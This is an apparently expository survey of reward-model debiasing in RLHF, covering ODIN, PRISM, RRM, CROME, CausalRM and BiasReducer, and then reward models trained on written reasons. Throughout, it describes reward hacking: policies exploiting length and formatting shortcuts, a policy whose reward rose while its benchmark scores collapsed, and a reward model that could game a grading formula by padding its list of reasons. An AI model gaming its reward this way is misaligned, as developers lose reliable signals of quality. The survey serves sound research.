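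Some of the remaining gap may exist because pairs with a shorter winner are harder. But a model can also favour longer answers while keeping the correlation across a batch at zero. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, with scores of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 500 and 600 tokens, with scores of 0.75 and 1.75. The longer answer scores higher both times, yet the correlation across the four answers is zero. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so the model can remove the correlation by lowering every score on prompts that call for long answers, without increasing the loss. Penalising the correlation between the *difference* in score and the *difference* in length within each pair would prevent this.

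The policies trained with ODIN did improve. GPT-4, the judge, is biased towards long answers, so Chen and colleagues ran many training configurations and compared the best policies at each average length. At 210 tokens and above on average, ODIN's policies beat those trained on the ordinary reward model, even though those policies had the benefit of a length penalty, clipped rewards and a larger search over settings. This held for both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm. Eight students who compared answers from policies of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

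A policy could also exploit weaknesses other than length, which may be why ODIN's gold score fell under PPO in Zhang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length and still reward a feature that is correlated with length. For example, if formatting and length have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, then "formatting minus half of length" has zero correlation with length and a correlation of 0.87 with formatting.

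### Several shortcuts in one loss

The obvious next step is a longer list. PRISM, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, takes any number of shortcut features $\phi_j$ and trains on

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \rho(r,\phi_j)^2,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the preferred answer's lead in score. The last term is ODIN's correlation penalty, squared and added up over all the features. $K$ measures how alike the two answers are in those features. It is close to 1 if they have nearly the same length, tone and so on, and close to 0 if they differ greatly. Subtracting it means that a matched pair needs a bigger lead to reach the same loss, so the model learns more from pairs in which the shortcuts can't explain the result.

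That idea is sensible, but PRISM applies it very weakly. Ye and colleagues never set $\lambda_1$ above 0.1, which gives a perfectly matched pair at most about 10% more influence. The correlation penalty probably accounts for most of PRISM's effect.

A program computes length and lexical diversity (the share of distinct words), and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. Including helpfulness is strange because, if it enters the penalty like the other features, as the description suggests, training penalises the reward model for giving scores that track how helpful an answer is.

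On RewardBench, an 8B PRISM model averaged 87.8. An ordinary 8B model from the group that assembled PRISM's training data averaged 84.7, and GRM, which needs no extra labels, averaged 87.0. (Ye and colleagues call their result the best overall, but their table gives NVIDIA's 70B HelpSteer2 model an average of 86.3 when its four category scores average 88.8.)

On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet its accuracy was 90.6% on Easy and 46.9% on Hard. That gap of 43.7 points is slightly larger than the 42.4-point gap for Skywork's ordinary reward model. The two models were trained on different data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the pattern is the same as with ODIN.

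### Borrowing answers from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mixes answers to other prompts into the training data, without naming any shortcut. The reasoning is that length, bold type and stock phrases are properties of the answer alone, while an answer's quality depends on its prompt.

In the Berlin Wall example, raters might prefer the long answer over "1989". Liu, Xiong and colleagues add four answers from two randomly chosen prompts, such as the winning and losing answers to requests for a pancake recipe and a cover letter. Both answers about the wall are labelled better than each of the four, so "1989" beats even a long, well-formatted recipe that won under its own prompt. This gives eight new pairs. Any two of the four added answers are labelled as tied under the Berlin Wall question, which gives six more.

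These labels need no rater, and they quickly weaken the link between length and winning. Every answer appears as a winner under its own prompt and as a loser under another prompt, so the longer answer wins about half of the eight new pairs. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original comparisons, it wins only about 51% of the time across the nine pairs that have a winner (the original and the eight new ones).

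Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which increased the dataset from 700,000 to 2.4 million examples. In the enlarged dataset, preferred answers are on average slightly shorter than rejected ones, presumably because a model that favours length makes most of its mistakes where the rejected answer is long.

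They trained a 9B model that reads both answers and picks one:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

The gain on Chat Hard, about 64 of 456 pairs, is larger than any gain SMORM got from attribute ratings. We would expect this method to help most on Chat Hard, since most of the wrong answers there respond to a slightly different request.

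Liu, Xiong and colleagues then used each reward model to label pairs for DPO and measured the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts with a win rate that corrects for length:

| Reward model | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
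| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM beat ODIN here even though its training did not explicitly target length. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, ODIN scored slightly higher than RRM (8.39 against 8.31). RRM without the tied pairs scored highest (8.44), so the ties seem to contribute little.

Training on these pairs need not remove every effect of such artefacts on the predicted preference, although Liu, Xiong and colleagues claim to prove that it does. A model could follow just two rules: an answer on the right topic beats one on the wrong topic, and the longer of two answers on the right topic wins. It would get every new pair right, including the ties, but still rely on length when comparing two on-topic answers, which is the only kind of comparison a policy will ever produce. RRM's measured gains must therefore come from how networks learn in practice. Training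 on the new pairs penalises a general preference for length, which is easy to learn, and a preference for length that applies only to relevant answers is presumably harder to learn.

### Pairs that differ in one quality

A model needs harder pairs to learn what separates two relevant answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, which uses a language model to write them. In one pair, the prompt is a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer introduces the table, explains how each cause warms the planet and adds that there are other causes. The rejected answer has the same table but leaves out most of the explanation and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist.

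1. **Name the qualities.** Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five, with weights: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1). For each one it also lists what would raise or lower it in an answer to this prompt.
2. **Make the good answer worse, one quality at a time.** In the accuracy version, greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". In the format version, the table becomes running text. In the conciseness version, the answer repeats itself. The original should beat each of these.
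3. **Make the bad answer better, one quality at a time.** The completeness version explains that the gases trap heat and notes that other causes exist. Each new version should beat the original.
4. **Check the rewrites.** Gemini judges whether only the intended quality changed. Nine of the ten passed. The attempt at a more concise version failed.
5. **Add ties.** Put two of these answers under an unrelated question, such as the one about the Berlin Wall. Both are now useless, so the label is a tie.
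6. **Filter.** As in RRM, keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The pairs with a winner use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reward a large difference.)

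This example also shows how hard it is to change one quality alone. The conciseness version says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, then adds a sentence saying that cleared land reflects sunlight back and that this causes warming. The added sentence makes the answer less accurate as well as wordier, but the answer still passed the check. The original preferred answer also contains a mistake, since cleared land usually reflects more sunlight than forest, yet it is used as the accurate answer in the accuracy pair.

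Length also changes. In at least three of the pairs that passed, the better version is clearly longer because it contains explanation that the other lacks. Srivastava and colleagues know this, and it is their main reason for adding ties, in which both versions should get equal scores under the unrelated question. But the two-rule model from the previous section satisfies these ties too.

CROME also includes a theorem showing that errors in the learned reward grow only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that changing a real quality never changes an irrelevant feature, and the global-warming rewrites break that assumption.

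### What CROME gained

Srivastava and colleagues started from about 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback and report gains over RRM of up to 5.4 points on RewardBench, 13.18 on its safety category and 7.19 on reasoning. These are averages over three training runs of a 9B model that picks between two answers:

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
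| Chat Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |

CROME is slightly worse on data like its training set and much better elsewhere, as we would expect from a model that relies less on shortcuts. On safety, it leads RRM by 13 points but ordinary training by only 9.7, because RRM did worse than the ordinary model. With a scalar reward model on the same backbone, CROME's average lead over RRM shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.0.

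CROME hardly improves on RRM on Chat Hard. Across three backbones and two types of reward model, it scored higher than RRM three times and lower three times. On reWordBench, CROME leads RRM by 8.0 points, but it already led by 5.3 points on the original items. Rewriting the items lowered accuracy by 15.1 points for CROME, compared with 17.9 for RRM.

The choice of generator matters a lot. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, CROME's lead over RRM fell to 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that CROME's strength does not come only from the generator's knowledge. One could equally conclude that half or more of the gain depended on the generator.

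They also used the reward models for best-of-n on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. With n = 2, the policy complied with 32.2% of the harmful prompts when CROME selected the answer and 32.8% when the ordinary reward model did. With n = 32, the figures rose to 39.4% and 42.1%. More optimisation therefore made the policy less safe with either model, but the decline was smaller with CROME.

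### Separating the vector without any labels

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes CausalRM, which needs neither a list of shortcuts nor rewritten answers. It compresses the backbone's vector into two parts, and the score comes from the first part only. The loss has four aims:

- The first part should predict which answer won.
- The first part should carry as little other information as possible.
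- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original vector, so that the model can't simply throw information away.
- The second part should be useless for predicting the winner. An extra head tries to predict the winner from it, and the training step reverses that head's gradient before it reaches the backbone, so the backbone learns to make the extra head fail.

The loss separates information by whether it predicts the label rather than by whether it makes an answer good, so length and flattery may not end up in the second part as intended. If raters favour long answers, length predicts the label. The fourth aim then pushes length out of the second part, and the first aim pulls it into the first part, which sets the score. Only the limit on information in the first part works against this.

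The results are better than this argument would suggest. One test used the planted opening mentioned earlier, "Sure, here is the response:". The training data had it in front of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. (The paper calls this sycophancy, but it is really a stock phrase.) These are average results on test pairs from the same source as the training data, along with accuracy on maths problems after PPO in a separate experiment:

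| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the planted phrase | Maths accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.4 points | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 4.0 points | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 1.7 points | 74.0% |

InfoRM is an older method that limits the information used to compute the score but does not split the vector. It provides most of the protection against the planted phrase, so the limit seems to matter more than the split. Yet PPO against InfoRM lowered the policy's performance on the maths problems from 66.9% to 48.0%, because the policy found other weaknesses in InfoRM.

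CausalRM's accuracy as a reward model rose less, from 83.0% to 85.6% on unfamiliar maths comparisons and from 59.7% to 62.3% on unfamiliar dialogue. In the maths experiments, the average score it gave also stayed nearly flat as answers got longer, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores.

### Editing the finished head

The methods above all retrain the reward model, whereas *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last layer of an existing one. Fein and colleagues had already removed a length direction from the input to a reward model's head. BiasReducer prepares a separate correction for each of several attributes and chooses among them for each new dataset.

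It first trains a small encoder on the reward model's vectors, using natural differences between answers and rewrites that change one attribute, so that one of the encoder's outputs tracks length, another confidence, and so on. For each attribute $a$ it finds the direction $C_a$ in which the vectors move as that output changes, and weakens the head along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a.$$

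With $\lambda = 1$, the head ignores that direction completely. BiasReducer picks the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary validation pairs by more than a set amount. On a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top-ranked edits. It doesn't need to know which answers in the new dataset are better.

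Across five reward models, the edit raised average accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for further training with RRM's pairs. On a set of human comparisons in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, accuracy rose by an average of 18.0 points, from about 33% to 51%. Style no longer decided these comparisons after the edit, but the models were also poor at deciding them on content. We should expect this from a method that leaves the backbone unchanged, because it can stop the head from using length but can't teach the backbone to recognise a false claim.

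Neither test set can reveal overcorrection, so anyone who applies such an edit should also measure Easy accuracy. When Liu, Miao and colleagues checked the effect of the edited rewards on policies, answers were less wordy and less sycophantic, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged their quality to be about the same.

### What each method needs, and how it can fail

| Method | What the developer must know | Extra material | Training |
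|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | The shortcut | Token counts | Whole reward model |
| PRISM | Every shortcut to be reduced | Counts and ratings by a language model | Whole reward model |
| BiasReducer | A list of possible shortcuts | Rewrites that change one of them | A small encoder |
| CROME | The true qualities, which a language model can name | About ten rewrites per pair, plus checks | Whole reward model, on 3.5 times the data |
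| RRM | Neither | Reshuffled answers | Whole reward model, on 3.4 times the data |
| CausalRM | Neither | None | Whole reward model |

ODIN, PRISM and BiasReducer can't be expected to remove a shortcut that is missing from their lists, and may make it worse. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the policy became overconfident instead. RRM covers any feature that depends only on the answer, but flattery often depends on the prompt too. "You're right, it was 1991" flatters only a user who has just suggested 1991, so RRM's reshuffled pairs, which put the answer under another prompt, never penalise the flattery. They may strengthen it, because they reward answers for responding to what the user wrote. CROME can do better if the generator writes pairs in which the accurate answer contradicts the user, but its recipe doesn't require them.

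Every controlled pair in CROME contrasts a text by Gemini with a text by another author. If Gemini's text always won, the reward model could learn to favour Gemini's writing. CROME avoids this because Gemini writes both the improved versions, which win, and the damaged versions, which lose. But the filter then discards pairs according to an ordinary reward model's mistakes, which could upset the balance. Before training, a developer should count how often Gemini's text wins among the remaining pairs, which takes a few minutes.

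Balancing the wins does not help if the generator misidentifies what makes an answer good. Gemini gave format a weight of 0.15 for the global-warming prompt, which is reasonable when the user has asked for a table. If it gave format the same weight for a question that needs one sentence, CROME would train the reward model to favour formatting as though it made the answer better.

A full answer often has to be long, but a correlation penalty doesn't account for this. In the earlier worked example, true quality $q$ had a correlation of 0.6 with length $\ell$. If a reward model measured quality perfectly and a penalty then forced its score to have no correlation with length, the best possible score would be $q - 0.6\,\ell$. This score ranks every pair correctly when the better answer is shorter, but only 71% of pairs when the better answer is longer. Overall accuracy falls from 100% to 80%,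 and the policy learns to leave things out. ArmoRM's verbosity penalty carries the same risk.

In practice the penalty competes with the preference loss, so the damage should be smaller than this. ODIN lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. RRM's four-point fall on Reasoning might be an example of this damage, since a correct proof or program can't always be short. Liu, Xiong and colleagues instead suggest that such artefacts matter less in maths and code.

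BiasReducer chooses edits for each dataset, which may make this problem worse rather than solve it. It ranks attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them, and has no labels to show whether that variation is justified. On a set of requests for detailed instructions, a good reward model's scores should rise with length. BiasReducer would then rank the length edit higher on the kind of dataset where that edit does the most harm.

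A small set of hand-made pairs can show whether a correction for length bias has gone too far. The developer takes prompts that need a complete answer, such as requests for a recipe or the steps for resetting a router, and deletes one necessary step from a correct answer, making it shorter but worse. If the corrected reward model prefers the shorter version more often than the original model did, it has been overcorrected.

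## Training reward models on written reasons

When raters explain their choices, they supply some of the information that CROME gets from a language model and ODIN gets from the developer, but they do so one pair at a time. A reward model can use these reasons in three ways. It can learn to imitate them, though the results have mostly been disappointing. It can read a reason before scoring an answer, which helps mainly when comparisons are scarce. It can also write its own reasons during reinforcement learning and earn reward for good ones. This third approach has produced the most promising results, though it is still unclear whether the reasons determine the model's verdicts.

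### Imitating human reasons

Imitation uses the standard language-model loss, which raises the probability of each successive token of a human's reason and verdict. If the verdict comes first, the reason cannot influence it directly, so the reason is an extra target that can help only by changing the shared weights. If the reason comes first, the verdict can depend on it, but the model has to write a reason for every comparison.

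In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained models to give the verdict before the written reason. The models were classifiers, not reward models, but the study measured reliance on shortcuts directly. One task was answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The other was deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In that task's training data, the word "sleeping" appears unusually often in contradictions, so it can serve as a shortcut. Ross and colleagues split the test items by whether such clues pointed to the right label, much as a developer can split preference pairs by length.

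They fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, using 1,000 to 100,000 examples for the sentence task and up to 7,598 for the questions. On the sentence task, training with reasons made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when data were scarce, but with more data it made three of these four models less robust on some of the tests. Results for the two T5 models were mixed, and on one challenge set they did worse with reasons at every data size. On the everyday questions, the smaller models tended to do worse with reasons at the full data size, and most gains on the hard items were no bigger than the noise. Within each family, the larger model usually benefited more.

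Ross and colleagues also ran the shuffling control that the SMORM experiments lacked. With 1,000 examples, BART-large got 73.8% of the hard sentence items right without reasons. Real reasons raised this by 2.0 points, while reasons shuffled among the examples lowered it by 2.5. The standard errors are 0.9 and 1.6 points, so neither change is certain, but the results don't support the idea that any extra text helps by restraining the model.

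On the everyday questions, training on reasons why the right option was right raised accuracy on hard items by 2.2 points, while training on reasons why the other options were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points. The reasons against wrong options still did harm when they were cut to the length of the reasons for the right one. This is discouraging for preference data, where much of what raters write criticizes the losing answer.

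NVIDIA tested a far larger model with the reason first. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a 70B Llama model on 6,766 comparisons and varied only what it learned to write. These are the RewardBench accuracies:

| What the model learned to write | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three full reasons per pair, each with a verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
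| One full reason per pair, with a verdict | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| A statement of which answer is better | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Only the number of the better answer | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The bare label gave the best overall result. Full reasons did better on Chat Hard, the category most relevant to shortcuts, but only by about ten of 456 pairs, and only when training used up to three reasons per pair. With one reason, the model scored 8.3 points lower on Chat Hard than with the bare label. The ordinary scalar model that NVIDIA trained on the same comparisons scored 92.7, higher than any of the four, and needs far less computation per answer.

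NVIDIA's explanation is that the training pairs resemble Chat Hard more than maths or code, so the reasoning in them transfers badly to the Reasoning category. The loss may also contribute to the problem. A justification averages roughly 100 tokens, and only one has to identify the winner, so about 99% of the loss concerns how raters phrase things. Wang and colleagues caution that a larger dataset, or one with more structured reasons, could give a different result.

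Results are still mixed for newer models trained on more reasons. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two models on 12,000 human critiques. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for a 4B Qwen model and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for a 12B Gemma model. On RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer in a third of the comparisons, Qwen lost 4.7 points and Gemma gained 0.6. The larger model benefited more here too, although the two models differ in more than size.

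### Reading a critique before scoring

A separate language model can write the reason for the reward model. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each answer without seeing the rival answer or the human label. The reward model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, then outputs a score. They trained it with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that requires a larger score gap between the two answers when the human preference was stronger.

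The critic is still needed after the reward model is trained, because the reward model takes a critique as input with every answer. Reinforcement learning therefore requires one critique for every answer the policy samples.

The benefit depended on the critic and on the backbone. These are RewardBench accuracies after training on 5,000 human comparisons:

| Backbone | Critiques from | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
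|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | None | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Command 35B base | None | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 |
| Command 35B base | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| Command R 35B | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
| Command R 35B | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

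GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised Chat Hard accuracy by 6 to 10 points on every backbone. Critiques from a weak 7B model lowered it by 15 points. On Command R, which had already learned from a lot of preference data, even good critiques lowered reasoning accuracy by 3 points and reduced accuracy on PandaLM, a separate set of human-labelled comparisons, from 63.4% to 51.3%.

Most of these models picked the worse answer in well over half of the ordinary Chat pairs, so they had probably learned from the 5,000 comparisons some preference that misleads them on such pairs. The problem disappeared with more data. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised Chat accuracy by at most 13 points, so reading a good critique evidently did not stop the models from following that preference.

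Critiques helped most when data were scarce. Training on 5,000 comparisons with critiques from Command R+, a 103B model, worked about as well as training on 90,000 without critiques. At 200,000 comparisons, critiques gave almost no overall advantage, though they still helped somewhat on Chat Hard. Ye and colleagues estimate that one comparison with a high-quality critique is as useful as about 40 without.

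Ye and colleagues tested whether the reward model mostly learns to follow the critic by having the critic, Command R+, score each answer from 0 to 10 itself. It gave the right answer the higher score in only 6.7% of Reasoning pairs, far below the reward models that read its critiques. Random guessing would give 50%, so the critic presumably gave both answers the same score in most pairs, and the test counts ties as errors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the reward model adds to the critic's judgment.

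Ye and colleagues did not train a policy against these models. Such a policy could hack the reward in a new way, by learning to write answers that attract favourable critiques, so the critic's shortcuts would matter as much as the reward model's.

### Letting the model write the reasoning it reads

A generative reward model can write a critique and then base its verdict on it. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model to do this without any human reasons. They sampled reasoning from the model and checked only whether the verdict at the end matched the human label. They used the samples in two ways:

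- **STaR-SFT** imitates the reasoning that led to right verdicts and discards the rest.
- **STaR-DPO** also uses the failures. It makes reasoning that led to a right verdict more likely relative to reasoning that led to a wrong one.

After training on 61,000 general comparisons, STaR-DPO was about as accurate as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on pairs from the same source (about 74%). On RewardBench it reached 81.9%, against 77.8% for the untrained model and 78.9% for a model trained to name the winner without reasoning. STaR-SFT hardly improved on the untrained model, so learning from the failures seems to have mattered.

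Training on maths, code and logic gave a clearer contrast. The Bradley-Terry model got about 94% of pairs from the training source right, but did worse than chance on RewardBench's Reasoning category. STaR-DPO scored 90.2% on pairs from the training source and 87.2% on the Reasoning category. The Bradley-Terry model had apparently learned something specific to its training source, which is consistent with relying on a shortcut.

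In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other names three kinds of animal in a full sentence. The untrained model took a familiar shortcut, choosing the second answer and praising its detail. The STaR-DPO model noted that the first answer lacked depth but chose it anyway because the user had asked for two.

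Mahan and colleagues also trained a reward model to imitate justifications that a model had written after seeing the right verdict. This reward model matched STaR-DPO on pairs from the training source but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Training to imitate GPT-4's reasoning gave worse results than the untrained model on both tests. They suspect that a model cannot reproduce another writer's reasoning on unfamiliar questions. If they are right, the same problem may explain why imitating human reasons has worked poorly.

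STaR-DPO reinforces any reasoning that ends in the right verdict, even when the reasoning is faulty. Faulty reasoning rarely produces the right answer to a maths problem, but a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a worthless reason leads to the right one half the time.

### Grading the reasons

The obvious response is to grade the reasons too. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team (a different group from NVIDIA's) do this with human reasons from HelpSteer3. Step labels grade the working of the model that answers the question, whereas this method grades the model that judges the answers:

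1. GPT-5 splits the human reasons into atomic points, as described earlier.
2. The reward model lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives a verdict.
3. A second language model, the checker, compares the two lists. It scores from 0 to 1 how fully the reward model's reasons cover each human point. A vague remark that the code has a logical error earns nothing if it does not say where.
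4. Each reason can match only one human point, so a single broad reason can't collect credit for several.
5. The matches determine a reward between 0 and 1, called average precision.
6. If the verdict is wrong, the reward becomes 0.

With $H$ human points, the average precision is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} m_k\,P_k,$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th reason on the list has a match and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that have one.

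Take the Berlin Wall question again. Suppose a rater prefers "1989" and makes three points about the long answer: it never gives the exact year, it opens with a pointless compliment, and most of it is background that the user did not ask for. The reward model picks the same answer and lists four reasons:

| Position | The reward model's reason | Match? | Share matched so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The long answer never gives the year | Yes | 1/1 |
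| 2 | The short answer is clearer | No | 1/2 |
| 3 | The long answer adds three paragraphs of unrequested history | Yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | The short answer is better overall | No | 2/4 |

Only rows with a match add to the reward, which is (1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56. If the two vague reasons came first, the reward would be (1/3 + 2/4)/3 = 0.28. With the wrong verdict, it would be 0 in either case.

Under this formula, a fifth reason doesn't lower the reward if it fails to match, and raises it to 0.76 if it matches the point about the compliment. The reward model can therefore exploit the formula by listing everything that might match. Wang and colleagues limit the list to a fixed length when they evaluate models, but not during training.

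They compared this reward with one that depends only on the verdict, using the same training pipeline:

| Reward model | Reward depends on | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

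Most of the gain is on JudgeBench, which tests difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. RM-Bench is closer to a shortcut test, and the gains there are 3.1 and 2.2 points. On its chat section, where style is most likely to mislead, the gains are 3.4 and 6.2 points. But these figures average over pairs where style helps and pairs where it hurts, so they don't show whether the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair got smaller.

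When the Qwen team used the 30B models to train a policy, the one with graded reasons also gave better results. The policy's score rose from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing prompts and from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard general prompts, though the second gain is within the margin of error.

### What happens to the reasons during training

Verdict-only training made the written reasons worse. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to check each reason for flaws. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% after verdict-only training, but was 0.05% after training with graded reasons. Reasons that mentioned only style also became much more common after verdict-only training, but were almost at their original level after training with graded reasons.

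The fall to 0.05% is weak evidence that the reward model's verdicts had come to depend on careful comparison. GPT-5 is instructed to keep only problems and errors when it splits up the human reasons, so praise for one answer can hardly ever match a human point and earns almost nothing. Any effective training would teach the reward model to stop writing such praise, even if the way it reached its verdicts did not change.

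A better test is whether the model finds the same points as people on a new kind of task. The table gives the average share of human points that the model's reasons covered:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

The model trained with graded reasons improved a lot on the kind of data it was trained on. On creative writing, it scored only 0.014 higher than the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance with 207 test items. Grading the reasons prevented the decline that verdict-only training caused, but it is less clear that it taught the model to find relevant faults in unfamiliar kinds of text.

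The Qwen team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, because its reward did not depend on the verdict. This is why the method multiplies the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term normally describes a model whose goals differ from what its developers want, and which behaves well during training so that training will not change those goals. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a reward model is concealing a goal, and a model that picks the right answer because of the emojis in it has learned a shortcut.

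### Grading with reasons from a language model

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to write most of its reference reasons, because human-written reasons are scarce. For most datasets, Gemini is given the correct verdict and explains it. For HelpSteer3, it merges the reasons of several human raters. During training, a checker tests whether the reward model's reason captures the main point of the reference reason. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and the reason passes, and 0 otherwise.

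They tested the reward models on HelpSteer3 comparisons, then used each to train an 8B policy, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before training:

| 14B reward model | Right verdicts | Right verdicts whose reason failed | Policy's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Verdict and reason | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

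The three models differ by only about two points in accuracy, but the policy trained with graded reasons did noticeably better. With 8B reward models, the pattern was similar (58.1, 57.6 and 59.7), although the policy trained with graded reasons got worse at following precise instructions.

Lai and colleagues also found that two reward models with similar accuracy had opposite effects when used to train a policy. RRM-32B, a reasoning reward model unrelated to the RRM method described earlier, got 74.7% of HelpSteer3 verdicts right, about the same as the untrained 14B model. But its reason failed in 59.0% of the cases where its verdict was right, compared with 40.0% for the 14B model. When the researchers trained a policy against RRM-32B, the reward kept rising while the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. With the untrained 14B model as the reward model, the scores kept improving.

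Across the reward models tested, the policy's performance had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 items that had both a right verdict and a passing reason, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. This result rests on a handful of closely related models, and the collapse with RRM-32B may account for much of it. Still, checking the reasons seems to be an easy way to get a warning that benchmark accuracy does not provide.

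### Checking the checker

If the checker makes mistakes, the reward model can learn to exploit them. Gemini 3 Pro is too expensive to call throughout training, so Lai and colleagues measured how well open models reproduced its decisions. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it most closely, with F1 scores of 90.7 on RewardBench 2 and 83.5 on HelpSteer3, where 100 is perfect agreement. The method only needs the model to check a reason against a reference, and GPT-OSS-120B was evidently better at this than at finding the reason itself, since its own reasons failed the check in 37.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3.

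The Qwen team compared two checkers, a fairly weak model and DeepSeek-R1. The average scores they gave each reward model agreed almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.983). But in training, each list of reasons gets its own reward, and two checkers with similar averages can still disagree about many single items.

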